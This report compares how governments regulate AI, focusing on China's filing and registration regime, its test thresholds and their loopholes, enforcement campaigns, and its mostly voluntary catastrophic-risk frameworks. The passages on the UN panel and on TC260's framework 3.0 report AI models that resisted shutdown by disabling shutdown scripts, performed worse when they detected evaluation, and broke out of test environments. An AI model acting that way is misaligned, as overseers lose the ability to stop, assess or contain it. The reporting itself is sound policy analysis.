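# Non-Western state oversight of AI in international debates about AI risk

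## State oversight of AI and the terms of the international debate

During the 2020s most large economies began to regulate artificial intelligence, in different ways. Some governments gave people legal rights against the companies that build and use AI. Some left disputes to the courts or relied on companies' promises. In others, above all China, companies submit AI services to officials for a check before opening them to the public. The regulator lists the services that have completed the check, and officials can later order a company to change or suspend a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reported in a November 2026 notice that 1,245 generative AI services, which produce text, images, sound or video, had completed its filing procedure by the end of October.

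Governments and experts also argue about AI risk with one another at summits, in the United Nations, and in the reports and rankings that feed into both. Some critics hold that Western framings crowd out countries that regulate through officials. A framing is the choice of which problems, actors and remedies a discussion treats as central. The critics' claim is a strong one, because it means that other regulatory traditions go unheard or unused for reasons beyond the merits of their rules or the power of their states. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) gives a small example in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, where he reviews a book of more than 600 pages on global AI governance. He finds a few pages on China and one substantive paragraph on the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania), and concedes that his own review is open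 to the same complaint. Such thin coverage does not prove crowding out, since a writer may pass over a country's rules because they address a different problem from the one under discussion, or because that country argues its case elsewhere.

### The working parts

State oversight is regulation in which officials check, register or approve AI services and can order changes, mostly without going through a court. China's rules for public chatbots are an example. Article 17 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service able to sway public opinion or mobilise people. Under an early version of the technical standard for this assessment, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers assess themselves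 against a list of requirements and submit a report. The Cyberspace Administration of China then publishes the filed services in a registry, and the finished app must show the name of the model and its filing number.

After launch, Article 19 still requires the company to explain to inspectors where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. If the service breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Regulators can take all of these steps without a judge's consent. As written, Article 17 requires companies to file with regulators, not to obtain a licence. The text alone does not show how officials use the filing requirement or whether it makes services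 safer.

Liability law, by contrast, addresses harm after it occurs instead of checking products beforehand. A driver hurt by faulty brakes sues the carmaker, and the court's award serves as a warning to other carmakers. Much of American AI law has developed through such lawsuits. In *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026), Xiaotong Sun of the University of Turku counts more than 70 copyright suits by the end of 2025 over the material developers used to train their models. This approach requires an injured party with the money and evidence to sue, and any remedy comes late.

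Rights-based law gives each person a claim even if they have not suffered a loss that a court could measure in money. For example, under the "right to be forgotten", someone in the EU can ask a search engine to remove a link to an old and irrelevant story about them. The individual starts the process, and regulators and courts can enforce the request.

Leading AI developers have made voluntary commitments in which they publish thresholds of danger and promise to restrict the release of models that exceed them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, points out in its preliminary report that the developers define these thresholds themselves and that no standard test or outside check exists to verify them.

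Every country mixes these tools. Western governments have long used official checks for medicines and aircraft, and the panel cites both industries as examples of the independent assessment that AI lacks. State oversight is therefore a set of tools that a country can apply to AI one year and drop the next.

### Bradford's three models

Most comparisons of national approaches start from the typology in *Digital Empires*, by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford (2024) describes the United States, the EU and China as the three powers able to shape the digital economy beyond their borders, and assigns each a regulatory model.

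The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, treats government intervention as a threat to prosperity and liberty, and expects the state to step in mainly for national security. Under the rights-driven European model, the state must steer the digital economy to protect fundamental rights, democratic institutions and a fair distribution of gains. China's model is state-driven. Its government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over citizens' communications, and has used private technology companies to carry out surveillance and control. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay drawn from the book, Bradford adds that the United States exports its model through its companies, China through the networks and data centres its firms build abroad, and the EU through rules that others adopt. She expected the American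 model to fade and the main contest to be between the European and Chinese models.

Bradford argues that when goals conflict, each government tends to fall back on its own founding principle. She does not present the models as pure types, and writes that markets do not always win in the United States and that the Chinese state does not control everything.

Aziz Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, starts from her account because he considers it the only comprehensive one in the field, but he doubts how well it fits. Sun also finds it useful, but cites Wenlong Li's objection that it overlooks disputes within each regime and the gap between written rules and enforcement. Nearly identical labels appear in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which distinguishes rights-based, market-flexible and state-centric types, and in the country table of *Pluralism in AI Governance*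 (2026), though repeating the labels does not test them.

Bradford's term "state-driven" describes whose interests prevail under a government's approach, whereas "state oversight" describes who checks AI and when. A government could use officials and registries to protect individual rights, and Bradford notes that the EU, like China, reserves a strong role for the state. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, places the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on the side of assertive state control.

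The United States has recently become harder to classify. Sun, whose account runs to early 2026, judged the market-driven label still valid at federal level. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and in March the White House advised against creating an AI regulator. Within months the Trump administration restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI accepted a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6, as Tsiphorah Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) describes the administration's swing, in a few weeks, from opposing any regulation of AI to "voluntary" review of the most advanced models. Chesterman adds that the government's testing of those models is classified. Of the five parts above, the United States had acquired an entry check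 and the power to halt a release, but no public registry or published standard. Even before these events, Brian Chen (2026), in a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, saw an incipient "Big AI State" in the government's active financing and steering of the AI industry.

### What "AI risk" refers to

People who agree that AI is risky often have different dangers in mind. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass harm from highly capable AI, through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. The UN panel warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than safeguards, which may lead to such harm. It reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

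A second concern is *harm to individuals and to social order*, much of which is already happening. The panel lists sexual deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse material, and chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes, which researchers have linked to several deaths. It also worries that persuasive falsehoods will erode the shared facts that democratic debate depends on. China's Interim Measures address many of the same concerns. Article 4 forbids discrimination and protects privacy and reputation, and Article 10 requires steps against addiction among minors. But Article 4 also obliges providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, so it combines user protection with political censorship in the name of safety. Governments that would ban quite different things can therefore agree to a phrase like "harm to society" in a joint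 text.

Many poorer countries worry most about being left behind. The panel reports that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Exclusion can also harm people directly. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

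Each meaning of AI risk calls for different remedies. Those who fear catastrophe want tests of the most capable models and limits on what anyone may build. Chesterman, for instance, thinks the main gap in global governance is the absence of red lines for uncontrollable AI, and that existing human rights norms and product liability law can handle bias and ordinary safety. To people with this fear, a registry of chatbots looks irrelevant. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, instead proposes a global hub for technology transfer and closer cooperation among developing countries, which a registry also does little to advance. The Chinese rules are best suited to bias and ordinary safety. Article 2 exempts AI that companies or universities develop and use without offering it to the public, so the rules do not cover a dangerous model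 that is still inside a laboratory.

Even one document can support all three readings. UN News' *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) reports that when the panel released its report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio stressed that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, spoke about divides between countries and the communities that depend on systems built without them in mind.

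### Rough labels

The terms "Western", "non-Western" and "Global South" are hard to avoid but easy to misuse. The figure that critics of Western dominance cite most comes from the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, most of those in the Global South. According to slides published by UNCTAD, the seven countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan's presence shows that this group, the G7, is united more by wealth and alliance than by a shared civilisation. The count ignores participation through the EU or the African Union and, by design, leaves out the UN's own work. The scientific panel later wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", a broader claim than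 a count of signatures can support.

Other countries fit just as badly. South Korea is a wealthy American ally that hosted one of the AI summits. India, a democracy of the Global South, focused its own summit on spreading AI's benefits among nations. *Pluralism in AI Governance* describes Brazil's main AI bill as centred on user rights, non-discrimination and public participation, which puts it closer to the EU's approach than to China's. China presents itself at the UN as a partner of the developing world, but Chinese and American companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models. For many states, their place in the AI economy may matter more than culture. CERRE groups together a varied set of states that prefer international harmonisation and soft law (guidance without legal force) because the private power they face is largely foreign.

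Here, "Western" means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the EU's members, Australia and New Zealand, along with the companies and research institutes based there. "Non-Western" means all other countries and the companies and research institutes based there, however those countries regulate AI. "Global South" does not include China, which is referred to by name.

### Where the debate happens

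Governments discuss AI in many forums. They meet at the AI summits, held so far at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the scientific panel informs. The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, have their own processes, and national AI safety institutes have a network. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical rules. China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and, since July 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The debate also draws on expert reports and scorecards that rank countries and companies. The panel calls the existing forums outside the UN "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and very little of what they produce is binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a rare exception. By contrast,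 a Chinese provider that ignores an order under Article 21 can lose its service.

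## How China checks and registers AI services

A company that has trained its own language model must complete a procedure called filing (*bei'an*) before it can open a chatbot to the public in mainland China. It has to check its training data, test the model's answers, send a dossier to the regulator and let officials try the product, after which it receives a filing number. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration.

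### Who has to file

The test in the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, whether a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, can be read narrowly or broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed account of how officials read it. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers said officials read the test broadly, counting almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public and sometimes products meant only for business customers.

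A 2026 guide for companies, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), turns the rules into a short decision tree. A company that does not offer generative AI to the mainland public has nothing to file. For a company that does, the requirement depends on whose model it uses. Our start-up trained its own, so it must file. It would also have to file if it ran an unfiled open model on its own servers. If it only connected its app to a filed model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), it would register with the local internet office instead.

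It can be hard to tell whether a company that adapts a filed model needs to register or file. A company that writes prompts for the model or links it to company documents stays on the registration path. If it retrains the model so heavily that it now controls a model of its own, it has to file. Regulators have published no figure for how much fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) triggers filing, so the guide's advice is based on an interpretation of practice.

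### The dossier and the training data

Bit Wise lists five attachments to the application: a security self-assessment report, the service agreement, the rules that staff followed when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The technical detail behind them is in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard written by TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaces the early version described above. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so the document does not bind companies by itself, but it sets out what evidence a filing needs.

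Before collecting any data, the start-up samples each source, whether a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that ranges from inciting subversion to breaching privacy, it must not collect from that source. After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. It needs a contract or licence for data it buys or borrows, a collection record for data it gathers, and consent for personal information. It may not collect pages whose owners have barred web crawlers. It must mix foreign material, which here includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, with domestic material in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define.

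The company then filters all the data and checks what remains. Staff review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio, video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the total, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The people who label data for training must pass an exam, and nobody may review their own labels.

Much of this depends on the company's honesty. Lawyers told Bit Wise that regulators struggle to enforce the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright, and an anonymous tech worker in Beijing argued that firms can hide data that breaks the rules. CSET's introduction to the final standard raises similar doubts, citing the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

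### The test questions

The standard lists 31 risks in a chatbot's answers, in five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values": subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law forbids. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information or psychological counselling.

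The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and refreshes it every month. It also needs two other banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. The second bank covers China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail this bank, so the company has to train it to discuss such subjects in an acceptable way.

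| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by staff | 4,000 items of each type | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean | 2 in every 100 |
| Answers, judged by staff | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
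| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 |

The rules for the answer test leave a company room to pass even if its chatbot fails every question on one risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, at least 50 must cover each of the 17 political and discrimination risks (850 in total), and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14 (280 in total). The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If it writes only the minimum 50 on incitement to subversion, a random draw of 1,000 questions will include about 25 of them. A chatbot that got all 25 wrong would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. If the bank had only 20 questions on privacy, getting all of those drawn wrong would lower its score by about one point.

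The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. The pass marks are averages, so a chatbot can fail completely on one risk and still pass. With 20 subversion questions in a bank of 500, a draw of 300 includes about 12 of them. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused the rest would score 96% and pass.

However, the 90% applies to the model's raw output, before filtering. Keyword lists and classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) screen what users type and what the chatbot replies. Bit Wise examined the 2024 draft in a second article, *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, and noted that its tests don't deliberately try to trick the model into bad answers. The final version keeps the same format of single questions and answers.

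### What officials do before launch

The company runs all the tests described so far itself. The standard allows it to hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost no company did. The start-up also has to create test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, whose officials or contractors then try the chatbot themselves. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail, although it may spend a long time adjusting and resubmitting.

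The regulator publishes nothing about what it tests at this stage. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to come first, but they disagreed on whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward documents to Beijing. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often want better scores than the standard requires. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

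Scholars disagree about whether registering an AI service in China amounts to getting a licence. Angela Zhang, a specialist in Chinese regulation, has written that many firms need only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that regulators treated registration like licensing, because they did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since officials can keep a chatbot offline by not accepting its filing. Zhang's description fits the older, simpler algorithm filing, which lawyers called largely a formality.

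These interviews are more than two years old, and Chinese technology policy moves in cycles. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis describes a loosening between 2022 and early 2025 to help growth, followed by a less settled period after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify filing and cut its costs. By then 190 models had completed filing, compared with 1,245 services by October 2026. Faster handling, more applicants or lower standards could each explain the increase. The CAC lists only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

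### After launch and after a breach

Once the provincial office is satisfied, the start-up gets its number and its chatbot goes on a public list. The standard still requires staff to monitor the service, and the company must repeat its assessment after any important update and announce a rule for suspending users who keep typing forbidden content. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds its chatbot producing illegal content must stop that content, retrain the model and tell the authorities. It must also keep records on users who break the law and report them.

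Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("Key developments in China's AI governance in 2025") summarises a 2025 TC260 guide that adds a threshold for emergencies. A company must report at once if serious incidents occur five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or may harm society. Examples of serious incidents include a grave breach of core socialist values and a large data leak.

If the Hangzhou chatbot started producing sexual content in role-play, the local internet office might summon its company. Shanghai's internet office did this in a similar case in June 2025, when it summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app on which users chat with virtual characters. Such a summons usually comes before the heavier measures in Article 21. Developers can also face criminal charges. A Shanghai court sentenced two developers of an app that made obscene content for profit, one to four years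 in prison and the other to 18 months, and both appealed, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

Regulators also enforce the rules through campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC began one against "AI application chaos" and made missing filings and registrations an early target. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's digest *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly", 2026), officials in the first phase acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), and had over 6 million pieces of content removed. When the campaign began, fewer than 1,400 services and applications held a filing or registration number. Many of the 14,000 may have broken other rules, but the comparison suggests that a large part of the market operated outside the filing system. Mondaq's guide describes a company that assumed the filing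 of the model it called covered its own app, until officials told it during a local inspection to complete the procedure itself.

### How many services have completed the procedures

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the official totals for 2025. *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), from the tracker Digital Policy Alert, covers the first batches of 2026. The newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the totals for the end of August and October. The May to August row in the table is the difference between published totals.

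| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–August 2026 | 244 | 201 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed twice as many filings in the four months after April 2026 as in the previous four, and more than twice as many registrations. The timing is consistent with the campaign having caused the increase, but a wave of new products could also explain it. By autumn, registrations were growing faster than filings, which means more of the new services were apps built on existing models.

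The totals are not a count of Chinese models or companies, as ABC Color points out. One company can file several services, and laboratories that never open a model to the public do not appear. The list, which began with websites and apps, now also includes assistants that run on phones. In September the CAC added products from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026). The standard has a separate clause requiring such assistants to have a keyword filter that updates whenever the phone is online, and to keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported.

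### The rules around filing

Filing a chatbot is one of several duties. China's algorithm registry dates from March 2022 and first covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or news item. Companies had ten working days after launch to enter the details, so the registry was a record and involved no check before launch. Rules on synthetic media extended it the following year. The Hangzhou start-up must also enter its algorithm there, usually before it files the chatbot, and Chinese lawyers speak of a "dual" system. The legal text for the two procedures is nearly identical. The stricter procedure, for chatbots, developed through practice, and one of the lawyers expected formal law to follow.

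Since 1 September 2025 the start-up has also had to label what its chatbot makes. It must show users a notice that AI generated the content and put a hidden marker in the file's metadata. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a clause on AI for the first time. The clause supports basic research and calls for ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The filing procedure is still based on the Interim Measures, which seven government departments issued and which rank below a national law.

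Chatbots that act as companions come under separate measures that took effect in July 2026. According to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026), the CAC's December 2025 draft would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and a new security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation if a user showed an intention to harm themselves, according to Mondaq's *China Issues Draft Rules On Interactive AI Services*. The final measures may differ. One service built to simulate human behaviour completed filing in September or October.

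China still has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, promised to speed one up, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows that none of the 14 draft laws due to go to the legislature that year was an AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover models from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* adds that the plans include transition periods, trial schemes for particular industries and a duty to disclose safety risks and incidents. As of early December officials had announced no date for a draft. A July commentary, Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, suggested writing algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law to give them more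 authority. If lawmakers do this, the start-up's paperwork might change little but have a firmer legal basis.

### Where the regime stops

Article 2 would exempt the start-up from filing if it kept its model for its own staff or sold it only abroad. Data protection law would still apply, but no official would test the model before use.

Other rules cover some of the same issues. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments proposed expert ethics reviews for certain research projects, including highly autonomous decision systems and systems that could steer public opinion. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would cover core technology for models that were trained on sensitive "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion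 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's ten best. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Access to a model through an app or API would also be exempt, according to the ministry's answers in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration"). These controls would govern who abroad can obtain the technology. China's frameworks for catastrophic risk are separate and mostly voluntary.

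Services provided from outside mainland China come under the rules even if they have no office there. If one breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked.

### One test for politics and safety

The standard uses the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", for everything on its list. Dangerous medical advice and criticism of the Communist Party both count as failures of *anquan* and lower the same score. A result of 93% alone does not show whether a chatbot's bad answers concerned drug doses or the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square.

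The standard does not treat all risks equally. The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It need not contain any for privacy, health or commercial harm. The bank of questions that a service should refuse has the same focus. Bit Wise concluded from the draft that political censorship was the bottom line. That is a fair reading of the standard's priorities, but its "core socialist values" category also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which regulators in many democracies restrict too.

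Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the state now builds political requirements into AI systems. Ordinary censorship removes a post after someone has written it. Filtering the training data and training the model to refuse happen before a user asks anything, and the user may never learn that an answer is missing. Some of that filtering also affects Chinese models released abroad. The duty to report users raises a second concern, because a question typed in private can reach the authorities.

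Officials rarely answer this objection directly. The People's Daily Online article comes closest. In it, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes law as a "safety valve" for AI, and a member of China's top political advisory body argues that cautious regulation controls risks while leaving room for trial and error. Both arguments defend regulation in general and do not address political speech. Article 4 of the Interim Measures suggests a reply. The content it bars is mostly illegal in China already, so chatbots get no special treatment. This will satisfy only those who accept the underlying bans. As an example of good enforcement, the People's Daily Online article cites the detention of a man in Jiangsu province accused of using AI to invent a story that two officials had been punished. A false story about named people can do real damage, but detentions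 like this also protect officials from embarrassment, and the article gives too little detail to judge which mattered more here.

### Who shapes the rules

So far this section has described officials setting conditions and companies meeting them. Two academic studies from 2025 argue that this top-down account leaves out a good deal.

In *State, society, and market*, Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu collected Chinese laws, policy papers, industry codes and company rules, focusing on content regulation and measures against addiction among minors. They conclude that the state, companies and the public produced the rules together, and they reject the "state-driven" label that Bradford and others use. In their view, commercial interests and social values shaped distinctive parts of the system, alongside the party's concern for its own survival. Northeastern University (2026), where Chen teaches, emphasizes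 that companies also police their content to keep customers happy.

Chen and Xu chose areas where this argument should do well. Parents, teachers and game companies all have reasons to limit children's screen time, so it is not surprising that many groups helped shape those rules. Chen and Xu leave politically sensitive fields for separate study, and they define AI governance broadly enough to include older internet rules. Their findings make it hard to argue that every Chinese AI rule serves only the regime, but they are less useful for understanding the political questions in the refusal bank.

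The drafting of GB/T 45654-2025 lends their argument some support. The drafting organisations included AI developers that would have to pass the standard's tests (Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek), as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2024) study likewise found that China's AI regulations came out of repeated rounds of policymaking, in which top leaders gave general guidance but were not the key players.

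Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), a working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, uses company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents to examine three roles of the state, including investor and buyer. As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake and uses board seats or special shares, while the founders run the business. As a buyer, it restricts what companies may do with government data, so firms often build their products with other data. This is evidence against the common idea that Chinese AI companies thrive on unlimited access to state records.

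The third role, regulator, matters most for the Hangzhou start-up. Cheng and Lim find that local governments steer AI companies largely through subsidies, tax relief, and cheap land and electricity. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) for research and model training. Superiors judge local officials partly on growth and technological progress, so cities compete for AI firms and advertise the results. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as an economic success. Officials who count filings as achievements have little reason to want filing to be difficult.

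Officials also hold back enforcement for companies they want to attract. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run commercial driverless taxis, although no national law settled who was liable for accidents. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city, and one hit a pedestrian that year. Firms also lobby. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on the national advisory body to propose rules for self-driving cars.

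Cheng and Lim do not try to measure how common such arrangements are, and they acknowledge that public documents cannot show every channel of state influence. Their evidence on enforcement comes mostly from taxis and delivery drones, where a city can gain jobs and investment by regulating lightly. It is less informative about chatbots, where a political mistake could hurt a local official more than losing an investor would. Subsidies are also a form of state direction, so the paper is more persuasive against the idea of rule by orders than against Bradford's claim about whose goals prevail. Baidu has dealt with both kinds of regulator. Its taxis ran ahead of national law in Wuhan, and its ERNIE model has two entries in the algorithm registry, one for the public app and one for the version it sells to businesses.

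## How China handles catastrophic AI risks

The filing standard for Chinese chatbots lists 31 risks, but none of them covers a model that helps someone build a weapon, attacks a computer network or escapes its operators' control. Chinese officials do worry about these catastrophic risks, and state institutes test for some of them, but most of what officials ask companies to do about them is voluntary guidance.

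### What the binding rules cover

When TC260 published the final filing standard in 2025, Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, noted in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and not with "frontier" risks, the new dangers that come with the most capable models. The standard does not require a question about nerve gas, though a company could treat one as a terrorism question. Filing also does not apply to a model that stays inside a laboratory.

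Newer legal texts have changed little. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law gives developers no new duties, and TC260's 2025 guide to AI emergencies does not explicitly address frontier risks.

Regulators have gone further on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters reporting, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. Developers should also tell users what an agent decides on its own and leave the final decision to them. The demands are broad, and a policy has less force than a regulation.

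The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. Chinese law forbids companies from selling products that fail a mandatory standard, whereas the filing standard is only recommended.

No rule yet gives officials an explicit power to stop a company from developing a dangerous model. Legal scholar Zhou Hui wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to be able to suspend the development or release of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Since then, two groups of scholars who draft model AI laws have added extreme risks to their proposals, though they have no say over whether the government adopts them. Officials can already delay a release in practice, as in 2023, when Chinese companies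 held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures. Officials could presumably do the same over a weapons risk, but only for a product intended for public release.

### TC260's safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is much broader. TC260 writes it under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024. The current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has separate guidelines for those who develop models, build applications on them, run those applications or use them. TC260 makes innovation the first priority and asks for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

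The passages on loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework have become more concrete with each version. Outlook India describes the first two versions. Wen Yuheng, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the other changes on the state television program *新闻1+1* ("News 1+1", CCTV, 2026). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* covers the risk grades.

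| Version | On loss of control | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Risks within the technology and in its use |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | Effects on jobs and ethics; five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown and deceived their evaluators | Separate categories for agents and for robots |

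In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. The reports also describe models that deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, and others that broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no models and did not run these tests. It lists these behaviours alongside hallucination as defects of present models, and discusses AI escaping human control separately, in its chapter on wider effects. The preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend as models begin to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

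TC260 draws a similar line between misuse and loss of control for cyberattacks. It worries about attackers who need only type an instruction in ordinary language, and separately about agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

In *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling AI risk warning"), the Korean news site OhmyNews (2026) compares the appendix on agents to a staff handbook. Under the appendix, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it.

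A company that does none of this faces no direct consequences. Wen told CCTV that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and that following it may win customers' trust. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Another expert described the intended remedy as company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Filing has so far relied mainly on self-assessment.

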